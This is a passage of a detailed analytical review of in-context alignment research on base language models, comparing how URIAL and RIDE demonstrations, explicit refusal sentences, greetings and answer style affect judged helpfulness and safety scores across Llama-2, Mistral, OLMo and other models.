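The sample answers that Lin and colleagues publish suggest that models often, but not always, copy URIAL's greetings. In a four-turn conversation about a cocktail, Llama-2-7B opened three replies with "Hello!", but answered the user's thanks with "You're welcome! I'm glad you enjoyed it." Llama-2-70B opened another answer with "Hey there!", which isn't in any of the demonstrations. When asked whether Facebook had changed its name, Mistral-7B began with a plain "Yes". GPT-4 still gave that answer 5 for engagement, citing the answer's invitation to ask further questions. These are a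 few chosen examples, so we can't estimate $p_1$ from them, but they show that an answer can get full marks for engagement without a greeting.

The judge also reads the forced opening, so "Hi, I'm happy to help" could raise the engagement score even if the rest of the answer stayed the same. To find out whether the phrase improves what follows, an experimenter would have to delete it before the judge sees the answer. Measuring the phrase's value in a prompt would instead require comparing two sets of demonstrations that differ only in that phrase.

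The two tests could also give opposite results for risky requests. Forcing every answer to start with "I'm happy to help" would probably make some answers less safe, because the phrase commits the model to complying, much as "I cannot" commits it to refusing. With URIAL's demonstrations, the model can still use the other opening, "Hi! I'm sorry to hear that."

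## Which wording in the demonstrations makes answers safer?

URIAL's answer about the stolen money declines the request, suggests better courses of action and ends with a warning. Only the refusal has been tested separately. In 2024, Huang and colleagues added the sentence "However, I cannot assist with that request" to a demonstration in another prompt, and the two smaller Llama-2 base models gave safer answers. The addition closed only part of the safety gap between that prompt and URIAL, so something else in URIAL's answers matters too.

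### Two harmless answers with different effects

Huang and colleagues first replaced all three of URIAL's answers with ones from GPT-4, keeping the questions, preamble and delimiters. Only one of the questions, about torturing a friend who stole money, calls for a refusal.

URIAL's answer is about 80 words long and begins "Hi! I'm sorry to hear that. However, I cannot assist with that request."

GPT-4's answer is twice as long and begins "I'm really sorry to hear that your friend stole from you." It then says that revenge "isn't a healthy or productive way to address the situation" and warns that retaliation could harm both people. The rest advises talking to the friend calmly, considering a mediator, and thinking about whether the friendship is worth keeping.

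Both answers express sympathy, warn against violence and offer alternatives, and neither helps anyone torture a friend. GPT-4's answer never says that it won't help, but it would probably still get a 5 for safety under the scoring instructions that Lin and colleagues wrote for just-eval-instruct, because an answer can earn full marks by redirecting the user.

As demonstrations, the two sets of answers had very different effects on the smaller models. This table shows the results for 100 risky requests, including those with the extra sentence:

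| Base model | Answers in the demonstrations | Safety | Answers scoring 1 or 2 | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | URIAL | 4.97 | 1 | 95 |
| Llama-2-7B | GPT-4 | 3.50 | 38 | 282 |
| Llama-2-7B | GPT-4 with the refusal sentence | 3.88 | 28 | 221 |
| Llama-2-13B | URIAL | 4.95 | 1 | 127 |
| Llama-2-13B | GPT-4 | 3.84 | 31 | 252 |
| Llama-2-13B | GPT-4 with the refusal sentence | 4.36 | 16 | 188 |
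| Llama-2-70B | URIAL | 5.00 | 0 | 119 |
| Llama-2-70B | GPT-4 | 4.92 | 2 | 127 |
| Llama-2-70B | GPT-4 with the refusal sentence | 4.93 | 2 | 129 |

With GPT-4's answers as demonstrations, about a third of the smaller models' replies were unsafe, even though the preamble forbids harmful content. The replies were hardly safer than those produced with the same preamble and delimiters but no demonstrations, which scored 3.19 and 3.78 for safety.

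GPT-4's answers worked poorly as demonstrations only for risky requests. On ordinary requests, the mean of the five scores fell by 0.13 for the 7B model, rose by 0.04 for the 13B and stayed the same for the 70B. Evidently, harmless demonstrations don't always teach a small model to give harmless answers.

The result also holds in other prompt formats. Huang and colleagues made the same swap with ChatML markers, with the Llama-2-Chat preamble, and with both. Across the four versions of the prompt, using GPT-4's answers as demonstrations lowered safety by 1.47 to 2.02 points on the 7B model and by 1.01 to 1.14 on the 13B. On the 70B model, the drop was at most 0.08.

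### What the refusal sentence changed

Huang and colleagues compared the two answers about the stolen money and suspected that URIAL's second sentence accounted for the difference in safety, because it is a clear refusal that the model can imitate. They inserted that sentence at the corresponding place in GPT-4's answer and changed nothing else.

Safety rose by 0.38 on the 7B model, 0.52 on the 13B and 0.01 on the 70B. Their text gives the 7B gain as 0.33, but their table gives 3.88 against 3.50, and the counts of individual scores confirm the table:

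$$\frac{23\times1+5\times2+0\times3+5\times4+67\times5}{100}=3.88$$

The number of answers with full marks rose from 58 to 67 on the 7B model and from 67 to 81 on the 13B, though with only 100 requests per model, some of the increase could be chance. The 70B model had almost no room to improve. Its answers to risky requests were about as short with GPT-4's demonstrations as with URIAL's, so GPT-4's indirect wording was probably enough to teach it to decline.

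Answers from the smaller models became about 60 words shorter. Huang and colleagues suggest that after refusing clearly, a model gives less advice related to the request, so its answer is less likely to include anything harmful.

The sentence may also work because it is easy to reuse. It doesn't mention theft, friends or revenge, so a model can copy it in response to almost any harmful request, whereas GPT-4's remark about revenge fits only a few. For a request about forging a document, for example, the model would have to generate an equivalent remark, which a small model may fail to do. Huang and colleagues didn't test this, but they could have by inserting a refusal that mentions the friend, such as "I won't help you hurt your friend".

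The sentence recovered about a quarter of the lost safety on the 7B model and nearly half on the 13B. GPT-4's answer about the friend was still twice as long as URIAL's and was mostly advice. The other two answers also still came from GPT-4, including one that explains how to fry a turkey in twelve steps. Those two answers might encourage a model to answer everything at length.

Two further tests would help to explain the rest of the gap. One is to put URIAL's whole answer about the friend between GPT-4's other two answers, which would show how much those two matter. The other is to delete the refusal sentence from URIAL's prompt, where its effect could be larger or smaller than when it is inserted into GPT-4's answer. If the suggestions and the closing warning are enough to signal a refusal, the score would hardly fall.

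Huang and colleagues report only safety scores for the prompt with the extra sentence, so we also don't know whether it made the models refuse harmless requests. A single example from Lin and colleagues suggests that a refusal in the prompt doesn't have to cause this. When asked for a new twist for a murder mystery, Llama-2-70B-Chat declined to promote "harmful or illegal activities". The base model Llama-2-70B, given the URIAL prompt that includes the refusal sentence, offered ten ideas. Lin and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the point, so it doesn't show how often either model refuses.

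### Do restyled refusals still refuse?

Hua and colleagues measured how restyling affects safety demonstrations, in which the user asks for something harmful. They took the 20 with the highest value impact from questions in SORRY-Bench, a dataset for testing refusals. They tested the styles they had used for ordinary demonstrations and added a refusal style, for which they told GPT-4o to refuse with a clear reason and then give safe advice on the user's underlying problem.

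The table shows the average value impacts:

| Style of the safety demonstration | Safety | Helpfulness | Depth | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.93 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Refusal | 2.19 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Three-part | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.10 | −0.32 |
| Lengthy | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.51 | −0.35 |
| Human | 0.29 | 0.67 | −0.02 | 0.68 |
| Combined | 0.31 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.74 |

The refusal style raised safety by 0.26 more than the unchanged demonstrations did, and the four other styles removed nearly all the benefit. Hua and colleagues conclude that safety demonstrations should use the refusal style.

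A simpler explanation, though, is that many of the rewritten answers no longer refused, since a friendly tone or some extra length seems unlikely to cancel the effect of a clear refusal. The instructions for the combined style are to begin with a sentence stating what the answer will list and then to list it in detail, and they include nothing about refusing. If GPT-4o followed them closely, it could easily have turned a refusal into a list of advice, like GPT-4's answer about the stolen money.

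Hua and colleagues publish only one safety answer in the combined style, and it is still a refusal. The user asks for eight insulting comments to post about a classmate called Andy, and tips for making them look less suspicious. The answer begins "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist you with creating insulting comments". It then recommends talking to a teacher or school counselor, gives eight tips for behaving well online, and ends with a reminder to use social media responsibly.

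This answer probably isn't typical of the 20. It belongs to a set of three demonstrations that raised safety by 1.96 on the same test instructions, compared with 0.60 for a similar set with no safety demonstration. If most combined-style answers had been as good, their average would probably have been higher than 0.31. Hua and colleagues searched for the best-scoring set, which would tend to favor an answer that still refuses.

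The comparison between the refusal style and the unchanged demonstrations has a different problem, which is that at least one of the "unchanged" answers already had the refusal style. Hua and colleagues print an answer about Andy among the original candidates, and the same answer appears word for word as the refusal-style demonstration in their final prompt. They also don't explain where the unchanged answers came from. SORRY-Bench contains only questions, and they say they had a language model generate the answers in the combined and refusal styles.

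The unchanged answers already raised safety by 1.93 points and must mostly have refused, so the 0.26 points don't measure the value of refusing over not refusing. They might measure the effect of giving a reason and an alternative more consistently. But GPT-4o could change anything else in the answer, so the result can't be credited to the reason or the alternative.

One of the ordinary demonstrations suggests that it is important to decline in plain words. A user asks how to opt out of a particular website's cookies. The assistant says "I am not able to access information" about specific sites, then explains how to control cookies in a browser. The question is harmless, yet this demonstration raised safety by 0.59, while the demonstrations about coffee, the broken window and related bands changed it by between −0.14 and 0.01. Perhaps any demonstration of an assistant saying that it can't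 do something makes a refusal more likely. However, this is only one example, and Hua and colleagues singled it out for its factuality score.

### Replacing one demonstration in a set of three

Hua and colleagues' better evidence comes from their three finished prompts, because they print the full safety answers for them. All three have URIAL's preamble and begin with the same two ordinary demonstrations, about coffee and mining. The third demonstration is the durian question, the request about Andy answered in the combined style, or the same request answered in the refusal style.

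These are the safety scores on just-eval-instruct:

| Third demonstration | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durian (no safety demonstration) | 2.81 | 4.13 | 1.79 |
| Andy, combined style | 4.17 | 4.50 | 2.44 |
| Andy, refusal style | 4.45 | 4.89 | 2.69 |
| URIAL, for comparison | 4.42 | 4.89 | 2.70 |

Replacing the durian demonstration with the one about Andy, answered in the combined style, raised safety by 1.36 points on Llama-2-7B, 0.37 on Mistral-7B and 0.65 on OLMo-7B. Changing the Andy answer to the refusal style added another 0.28, 0.39 and 0.25 points, respectively. On Llama-2 and OLMo, most of the improvement came from having any demonstration that refuses a harmful request. On Mistral, the wording of that demonstration mattered about as much as its presence.

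The comparison between the combined style and the refusal style is unusually well controlled. The question, the preamble and the other two demonstrations are the same, and both answers refuse in their first sentence. But the combined-style answer is about 300 words long, compared with about 115 for the refusal-style answer, and it adds a numbered list and a closing reminder. The length, the list or the reminder could have made it the less effective demonstration.

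The list seems a likely cause. The user asked for eight comments and some tips, and the answer refuses but then gives eight tips, although good ones, in the kind of list the user asked for. A small model might copy the list more readily than the refusal. Testing this would require adding the same eight tips to the refusal-style answer or removing them from the combined-style answer.

The refusal-style answer was safer even though it doesn't match the two long, structured answers before it. Hua and colleagues had expected a consistent style across the demonstrations to help. Style also affects safety in models that have been fine-tuned, or trained further on example answers. *When Style Breaks Safety* (Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on a particular style, such as lists, makes a model more vulnerable to harmful requests in that style. Its remedy, a small amount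 of safety training data in the same mix of styles, kept the models safer than the other defenses it compared.

The exact words of a refusal seem to matter less than whether it is explicit. URIAL and the refusal-style prompt use different questions and refusals, but their safety scores are within 0.03 of each other on all three models. The choice of safety demonstration also made little difference for prompts with a refusal-style answer. These raised safety by an average of 2.23 points when Hua and colleagues started from randomly drawn demonstrations, compared with 2.24 when they started from the highest-ranked ones. For prompts with a combined-style answer, random selection reduced the gain from 1.96 to 1.67. This would make sense if only some combined-style rewrites refuse clearly, while refusal-style rewrites do so more reliably.

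Including a safety demonstration only slightly lowered the quality of answers to ordinary requests. Compared with the durian version, the refusal-style version lowered helpfulness by 0.14 on Llama-2-7B and 0.09 on Mistral-7B. The largest drop was in Mistral-7B's depth score, from 4.42 to 4.16. These drops may come from having one fewer ordinary demonstration rather than from the refusal itself.

OLMo-7B's scores in this experiment warrant caution because they come from incomplete demonstrations. The prompts exceeded the model's 2,048-token limit, so Hua and colleagues deleted parts of the lists at random.

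The other result is harder to explain. A set of three plain demonstrations also included a refusal, yet Llama-2-7B scored only 2.55 for safety with it. The preamble alone gave 2.24, so the plain set added 0.31, far less than the 1.93 that a single unchanged safety demonstration added in the earlier test. That test used only 50 instructions, about ten of them risky if they had the same mix as the whole benchmark, so a different sample could explain some of the difference. A refusal may also work less well when the demonstrations around it are plain, but Hua and colleagues don't say which refusal the plain set contained, so we can't separate the effect of its wording from that of the other demonstrations.

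### Safety with one demonstration and with eight

A large base model may not need an example refusal if the prompt has a preamble with safety rules. In 2023, Lin and colleagues removed two of URIAL's three demonstrations, the refusal and the detective answer, leaving the preamble and the renewable-energy demonstration, which is unrelated to safety. Llama-2-70B's safety score fell only from 4.96 to 4.88.

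The same model had scored 1.50 with only delimiters. The shortened prompt adds both the preamble and a demonstration, so this comparison doesn't show that the renewable-energy answer caused the improvement. In tests by Huang and colleagues, the preamble alone accounts for a large increase.

Smaller models did much worse without a refusal in the demonstrations. Llama-2-7B scored only 2.81 with the durian version of the prompt, which has the same preamble and three harmless demonstrations. This agrees with the GPT-4 swap, where the 70B model hardly needed an explicit refusal but the 7B model did.

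Lin and colleagues also went the other way and expanded URIAL to eight demonstrations. They added one each on mathematics, coding, poetry, a procedure and safety. Safety on Llama-2-7B rose from 4.29 to 4.97, nearly the top of the scale, while every other score fell:

| Llama-2-7B | Helpfulness | Clarity | Factuality | Depth | Engagement | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URIAL, three demonstrations | 4.22 | 4.81 | 4.16 | 3.88 | 4.65 | 4.29 |
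| URIAL, eight demonstrations | 4.08 | 4.79 | 4.09 | 3.68 | 4.61 | 4.97 |

The gain may come from the second safety demonstration, since two refusals of different requests would make it clearer that the first refusal wasn't specific to stolen money. This is a guess, because the prompt also gained four other demonstrations and doubled in length. On Mistral-7B, safety rose from 4.92 to 5.00, and the other scores rose or fell slightly.

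Llama-2-7B may have scored lower on ordinary requests because its answers were shorter, rather than because the second safety demonstration made it too cautious. Its scores dropped most for depth. If one of the added demonstrations had a short answer, as a simple mathematics problem might, the model could have copied its length. Running the eight-demonstration prompt without its second safety demonstration would show whether that demonstration accounts for both the gain and the losses.

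Llama-2-7B's results with URIAL also show that prompts with the same refusal wording can get different safety scores. The model scored 4.29 with the original prompt in tests by Lin and colleagues, and 4.97 with a later version in tests by Huang and colleagues. Both prompts include the same answer about the stolen money, but the later one puts it second instead of first and drops the detective's question, which sounds risky but gets a full answer. Either change could make a model more likely to refuse, though the groups used different judges and test samples, which may account for some of the gap.

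### Refusals, alternatives and closing disclaimers

The safety demonstrations in these experiments combine refusals, alternatives and warnings in different ways:

| Answer in the safety demonstration | Explicit refusal | Alternatives | Warning or reminder | Safety, Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URIAL | Yes | Speak to someone trusted, report the theft | At the end | 4.97 |
| GPT-4 | No | Talk to the friend, involve a mediator | In the first paragraph | 3.50 |
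| GPT-4 with the refusal sentence | Yes | Same as GPT-4 | Same as GPT-4 | 3.88 |
| Andy, refusal style | Yes | Speak to a teacher or counselor | After the refusal | 4.45 |
| Andy, combined style | Yes | Speak to a teacher or counselor, eight tips | Throughout and at the end | 4.17 |

The first three scores come from Huang and colleagues and the last two from Hua and colleagues, so scores can be compared only within each group.

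The second and third rows are the only pair that differ in just one element, the explicit refusal. Including it made answers safer on all three sizes of Llama-2, though only negligibly on the largest.

The effect of offering alternatives is unknown, because all five answers offer some. GPT-4's answer shows that alternatives and a warning aren't enough for a small model. Finding out whether they help at all would require comparing URIAL's answer with the bare apology it replaced. Hua and colleagues believe that the advice after a refusal preserves helpfulness, because the original demonstration about Andy raised helpfulness by 0.47 as well as safety by 1.95. But the French press demonstration raised helpfulness by a similar 0.52, so any sensible question and answer may make a base model about that much more helpful.

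Offering too many alternatives might make a refusal less effective. Relative to others from the same group, the two least safe prompts in the table are those in which advice takes up the most space. But both also have the longest safety answers, and the GPT-4 version has no refusal, so this is weak evidence at best.

No experiment has removed a closing disclaimer while keeping the rest of the answer, but existing comparisons suggest that the disclaimer isn't essential. The refusal-style answer about Andy briefly explains why online harassment is harmful and ends by offering to suggest "healthier approaches" to difficult classmates, with no final warning. It led to the same safety scores as URIAL. The combined-style answer, which ends with a reminder to behave responsibly, led to lower scores.

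A disclaimer is not enough by itself either. GPT-4's turkey answer ends with "Remember, safety is paramount", but with that answer in the prompt, Llama-2-7B still gave unsafe replies to 38 of 100 risky requests. A model could easily learn from such an answer to give instructions and then add a warning.

The scoring instructions reserve the lowest safety score for answers that promote harm or give dangerous instructions, and nothing in them suggests that a warning at the end makes up for this. A disclaimer in a demonstration would therefore raise the score much only if it changed what the model says before its own disclaimer.

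Disclaimers may be more useful on requests that are legitimate but physically dangerous, such as how to fry a turkey. Just-eval-instruct can't detect such a benefit because it doesn't score safety on its ordinary requests. Hua and colleagues did score safety on AlpacaEval's ordinary instructions, and for each base model, the scores with their three prompts and URIAL were all within 0.02 points of each other. But few of those instructions are likely to involve danger, so a useful warning about hot oil would barely change the average.

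## Do the results hold across base models and sizes?

On just-eval-instruct and the first turn of MT-Bench, demonstrations raised the score of every base model tested both with and without them. But the choice of demonstrations made a large difference for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and very little for the 70-billion version, and demonstrations that helped one model sometimes did nothing for another.

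### Are larger models less sensitive to the prompt?

Huang and colleagues gave Llama-2 eight versions of URIAL, swapping its delimiters, preamble and demonstration answers for one alternative each. The gap between the best and worst average scores was 0.47 on the 7B model, 0.20 on the 13B and 0.07 on the 70B. They conclude that larger models are more robust to changes in the prompt.

The separate scores give a more mixed picture. This table shows the gap between the highest and lowest result across the eight prompts:

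| Score | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Clarity | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Factuality | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Depth | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Engagement | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Safety | 2.22 | 1.14 | 0.08 |

The largest change is in safety, where the smaller models did much worse when the demonstrations included no explicit refusal for them to copy. The gap in the mean of the other five scores shrinks from 0.32 on the 7B model to 0.15 on the 13B and 0.09 on the 70B.

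Larger models might need less guidance, or their scores might be too close to the maximum of 5 to rise much. With the original URIAL prompt, the 70B model scored 4.93 for helpfulness, so no other prompt could have added more than 0.07. Depth is the best way to tell these explanations apart because the 70B model's depth scores, between 4.32 and 4.57, left room for improvement. They varied as much as the smaller models' depth scores, which suggests that the limit of 5 hides some of the 70B model's sensitivity to the prompt.

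At least for safety, the larger model was less sensitive to the prompt, and the limit on scores can't fully explain why, because a bad prompt could still have lowered its score. With GPT-4's answers as demonstrations, the 7B model's safety score fell as low as 2.75, while the 70B model's never fell below 4.92.

Which demonstrations worked better also depended on model size. Compared with URIAL's demonstrations, GPT-4's answers raised depth by an average of 0.20 on the 70B model and about 0.15 on the 13B, but lowered it by 0.09 on the 7B. The 7B model wrote about 400 words per reply after GPT-4's demonstrations, roughly twice as many as the 70B model. It probably copied their length without enough content to fill it.

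### Tests with more room on the scale

Huang and colleagues also ran the three models on MT-Bench, testing each with the question alone, with URIAL, and with whichever prompt had done best for that model on just-eval-instruct. None of the models came close to the maximum score of 10.

| Llama-2 | Bare question | URIAL | Best prompt from just-eval-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 2.24 | 3.35 | 3.13 |
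| 13B | 2.51 | 3.74 | 3.59 |
| 70B | 3.46 | 5.34 | 5.68 |

URIAL added 1.11 points on the 7B model, 1.23 on the 13B and 1.88 on the 70B. The largest model gained the most from having a prompt, which is evidence against the idea that it needs less guidance.

The two prompts also differed most on the 70B model, by 0.34 points. But that model's alternative prompt had new delimiters and GPT-4's answers, while the smaller models' alternatives changed only the delimiters, so the larger gap could reflect the larger change. For the two smaller models, the prompt that won on just-eval-instruct did worse than URIAL here, so a prompt's ranking can change with the benchmark as well as the model.

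On some tasks, URIAL made the models worse. IF-Eval consists of 541 requests with requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit. URIAL lowered the average accuracy from 26.5% to 20.6% on the 7B model and from 30.0% to 25.0% on the 13B, but left the 70B almost unchanged (30.9% and 31.1%). Perhaps the smaller models kept to the format of the demonstrations when the user had asked for something else.

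On factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset, accuracy fell more for larger models, by 3.2 percentage points on the 7B model, 6.1 on the 13B and 7.9 on the 70B. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that aligning a model weakens its use of what it knows. However, they counted a response as correct only if the answer appeared in the first sentence. A model that has learned to begin with "Hello!" or a general introduction could therefore score lower even if it has lost no knowledge. Larger models have more correct answers to lose in this way, which could explain why their accuracy fell further.

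### RIDE and URIAL on three base models

Size isn't the only difference between base models, and RIDE provides a comparison at roughly the same size. Hua and colleagues compared URIAL with their best mixed set, which has two ordinary demonstrations in the combined style and one refusal. These are the results on just-eval-instruct:

| Base model | URIAL, average | RIDE, average | URIAL, words per answer | RIDE, words per answer |
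|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4.15 | 4.16 | 240 | 238 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.50 | 4.60 | 215 | 253 |
| OLMo-7B | 3.51 | 3.48 | 204 | 190 |

RIDE had a clear lead only on Mistral, which was also the only model that wrote longer answers with RIDE. Most of the gain came from depth (0.26) and helpfulness (0.17), while factuality and safety didn't change. On Llama-2, where answers were the same length with both prompts, no score changed by more than 0.05. With three models, this link between length and RIDE's lead could be a coincidence, but it fits the earlier evidence that length and depth are correlated.

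The result for OLMo doesn't tell us much about the style, because that model received RIDE's lists with parts missing.

RIDE's set of three ordinary demonstrations has no refusal, and it did better than URIAL on all three models on the AlpacaEval instructions. The gain was 0.22 points on Mistral, 0.09 on Llama-2 and 0.06 on OLMo. On the first turn of MT-Bench, the pattern was reversed:

| Base model | URIAL, first turn | RIDE's ordinary set, first turn |
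|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.49 | 6.01 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.49 | 7.26 |
| OLMo-7B | 4.54 | 5.13 |

Mistral benefited most on the general instructions but lost 0.23 points on MT-Bench, while the two weaker models gained more than half a point. We therefore can't say that one of these models is more responsive to style overall.

RIDE's own prompts ranked more consistently across the three model families. On the AlpacaEval instructions, all three models scored highest with the ordinary set, then with the set that had a combined-style refusal, and lowest with the set that had a refusal-style answer, though OLMo's three scores were within 0.02 points of each other. Safety scores on just-eval-instruct followed the opposite order for every model.

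### URIAL on stronger base models

Zhao and colleagues compared URIAL on nine base models with the official chat versions. They ran some of the tests themselves and took most of the URIAL scores from its code repository.

| Base model | URIAL, first turn | URIAL, second turn | URIAL, average | Chat version, first turn | Chat version, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.75 | 3.91 | 4.83 | 7.14 | 5.91 |
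| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 6.61 | 7.11 | 7.37 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 | 4.65 | 5.75 | 8.29 | 7.42 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 5.09 | 6.40 | 8.96 | 8.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 5.31 | 6.13 | 8.27 | 7.73 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 5.86 | 6.67 | 7.31 | 6.39 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.99 | 5.55 | 6.27 | 8.06 | 7.21 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 8.28 | 7.14 | 7.71 | 8.78 | 8.25 |
| GPT-4-Base | 7.96 | 5.04 | 6.50 | 8.96 | 9.03 |

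A stronger base model didn't always score higher with the same prompt. Llama-2-70B averaged 7.11, but the newer Llama-3-70B averaged 6.40 and GPT-4-Base, the untuned version of GPT-4, averaged 6.50. The drop came from the second turn. On the first turn, Llama-3-70B (7.71) and GPT-4-Base (7.96) scored slightly higher than Llama-2-70B (7.61).

The first-turn score with URIAL still rose by only 0.10 between Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-70B, while the chat version's score rose by 1.59. Either URIAL brings out less of what the newer base model can do, or Meta's post-training adds more than it used to. The table has no scores for these base models without URIAL, so we can't tell how much the prompt helped each one.

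URIAL beat the chat version on the first turn only for Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had used in their original tests. Zhao and colleagues suggest that URIAL may suit those models better than later models.

The scores by subject, which combine both turns, suggest that GPT-4-Base had the ability to answer well but didn't maintain the style of a good assistant. It beat Llama-2-70B in coding, mathematics, reasoning and information extraction. But it scored 5.93 on the humanities and 6.10 on writing, compared with 9.75 and 9.50 for Llama-2-70B. The far weaker Llama-2-7B also beat it on both. The quality of a history answer or an essay depends heavily on presentation and completeness, so a prompt that doesn't establish these well would lower scores most in those subjects.

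The absolute scores also depend on who ran the test. Huang and colleagues got an average of 5.34 for Llama-2-70B with URIAL, 1.77 points lower than in this table. Their score for the chat version was also lower, by 0.89 points, so differences in judging may explain about half of the gap. The rest could come from the later version of URIAL, the compressed model or the decoding settings.

### Do good demonstrations transfer?

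Zhao and colleagues tested transfer directly. They had searched Evol-Instruct for demonstrations that raised Mistral-7B-v0.2's score when added to URIAL, and then used the same demonstrations on Mixtral-8x22B and a version of Llama-2-7B trained to handle longer inputs. The scores are for the first turn of MT-Bench:

| Prompt | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-2-7B, long input | Mixtral-8x22B |
|---|---|---|---|
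| URIAL | 6.99 | 5.19 | 8.28 |
| With one added demonstration | 7.46 | 5.56 | 8.36 |
| With two | 7.69 | 5.57 | 7.79 |
| With three | 7.68 | 5.10 | 8.58 |

The same pair of demonstrations raised the score by 0.70 points on Mistral and 0.38 on Llama-2 but lowered it by 0.49 on Mixtral. Zhao and colleagues think the best demonstrations may differ between base models because of their training. The search for demonstrations could also explain part of the difference, since it optimized the score on Mistral alone.

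A broader effect did carry over from Llama-2-7B to Mistral-7B. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, tested how closely prompts can make the two base models imitate their chat versions. They reduced each answer to a set of word stems, so that "treat" and "treating" count as the same word, and measured the overlap between two answers $A$ and $B$ as

$$\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

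On 434 questions about controversial topics, URIAL raised the overlap between the base model's answers and the chat model's from 0.11 to 0.24 for Llama-2, but only from 0.23 to 0.26 for Mistral. These scores use the closest of five answers drawn from the base model for each question. Without demonstrations, Mistral's answers were about three times as long as Llama-2's, which may be why they overlapped more to begin with.

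Lake and colleagues then kept URIAL's questions but replaced its answers with ones from each model's chat version. The overlap rose slightly again, to 0.26 for Llama-2 and 0.28 for Mistral. But with demonstrations from its own chat version, Mistral resembled Llama-2's chat version as much as it resembled its own. The base model seems to have picked up a general assistant style rather than the habits of a particular assistant.

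They scored quality only for Llama-2. On the controversial questions, the chat model's demonstrations raised depth from 3.18 to 3.77 and helpfulness from 4.00 to 4.29, while engagement fell from 3.79 to 3.50. On 50 other open-ended questions, all three scores rose. Answers also became at least a third longer on both sets, so style and length again changed together.

### Why do follow-up questions go wrong?

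On the second turn of MT-Bench, base models prompted with URIAL scored well below their chat versions, except for Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, where the gap was about half a point. Harder questions can't be the main reason, because Llama-3-70B with URIAL lost 2.62 points from the first turn to the second, while its chat version lost 0.45 on the same questions. GPT-4-Base with URIAL lost 2.92, while GPT-4 gained slightly.

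As Zhao and colleagues added single-turn demonstrations to the prompt, first-turn scores rose and then leveled off, but second-turn scores kept falling, eventually below what the base models scored with no demonstrations. They think the model learns to answer in the style of a single exchange and doesn't adapt to a longer conversation.

URIAL's layout may make this worse. It presents three unrelated questions in a row under the same label that it then uses for the user's follow-up. None of the demonstrations includes a query that depends on the previous answer, so the model may treat the follow-up as a new topic.

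Two other results support the idea that the demonstrations cause the weak second-turn scores. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which can already hold a conversation, scored 7.18 on the second turn without a prompt and 6.48 with URIAL. When Zhao and colleagues trained the base models on the same kind of single-turn examples instead of putting them in the prompt, second-turn scores rose with the number of examples. A model can therefore learn to handle follow-ups from single-turn training examples, but copying such examples from the prompt seems to interfere with this ability.

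As a remedy, the researchers added a follow-up question and answer to each URIAL demonstration. They also tried adding two-turn examples based on SkillMix, for which GPT-4o wrote the second question and answer. Some prompts included a separation tag, a line marking which examples had one turn and which had more.

| Demonstrations | Mistral-7B-v0.2, first turn | Mistral-7B-v0.2, second turn | Llama-3.1-8B, first turn | Llama-3.1-8B, second turn |
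|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 5.68 | 6.25 | 5.17 |
| URIAL | 6.99 | 5.55 | 6.95 | 5.31 |
| URIAL with two turns | 7.18 | 5.68 | 7.31 | 6.44 |
| URIAL and three two-turn examples | 7.46 | 5.88 | 7.21 | 6.43 |
| The same with a separation tag | 7.20 | 6.31 | 7.22 | 6.71 |

Extending URIAL to two turns raised Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score by 1.13 points, far more than it raised the first-turn score. Mistral's second-turn score rose by only 0.13, back to its level without demonstrations. The separation tag then added 0.43 points on Mistral and 0.28 on Llama, probably because it made clear that some of the exchanges belonged together. Even with the best of these prompts, Mistral scored 0.90 points below its chat version, and Llama scored 1.02 below its own. Using six two-turn examples instead of three did not improve the scores further.

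Single-turn examples can also improve second-turn answers, as two-turn examples can. In tests by Hua and colleagues, RIDE's three ordinary demonstrations, all single-turn, raised the second-turn score of Mistral-7B-v0.1 from 5.44 to 6.22, but changed the scores of Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B by less than 0.1.

### Newer base models

The style ablations mostly use models from 2023 and early 2024. Zhao and colleagues tested the newest, Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta released in July 2024. The experiment on first tokens used the much newer Gemma4-31B but didn't vary the style of the demonstrations.

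URIAL still helped the stronger models from 2024. In Song and colleagues' tests on AlpacaEval 2.0, it raised the win rates of Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-2-27B by 5.3 to 7.3 percentage points. These gains are for the complete prompt, so they don't show whether the greeting, the lists or the length of the demonstrations still has the same effect.

The separate effects may well differ in newer base models. Web text collected since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 probably includes many answers written by assistants, and developers may deliberately add examples of instructions and answers. A base model trained on such text could already tend to give structured, friendly answers, so restyled demonstrations would change its answers less. Chat models are the extreme case of this tendency, and URIAL lowered the score of the one that Zhao and colleagues tested.

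Their fine-tuning experiments give a hint of this. Training on Evol-Instruct gave worse results than training on the higher-quality SkillMix, but the gap was much smaller for Llama-3.1-8B than for Mistral-7B-v0.2. They suggest that better original training may partly make up for weaker examples. However, this result is about training examples rather than prompt examples, and Llama-3.1-8B was far from robust when its demonstrations paired questions with the wrong answers.

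A direct test would repeat RIDE's comparison of plain and restyled answers on two base models of the same size, one trained only on text from before ChatGPT and the other on recent text. Both would receive the same demonstrations and use the same decoding settings. If assistant-style text in training explains the difference between models, restyling should help the older model more.

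## Which of the measured differences are larger than the noise?

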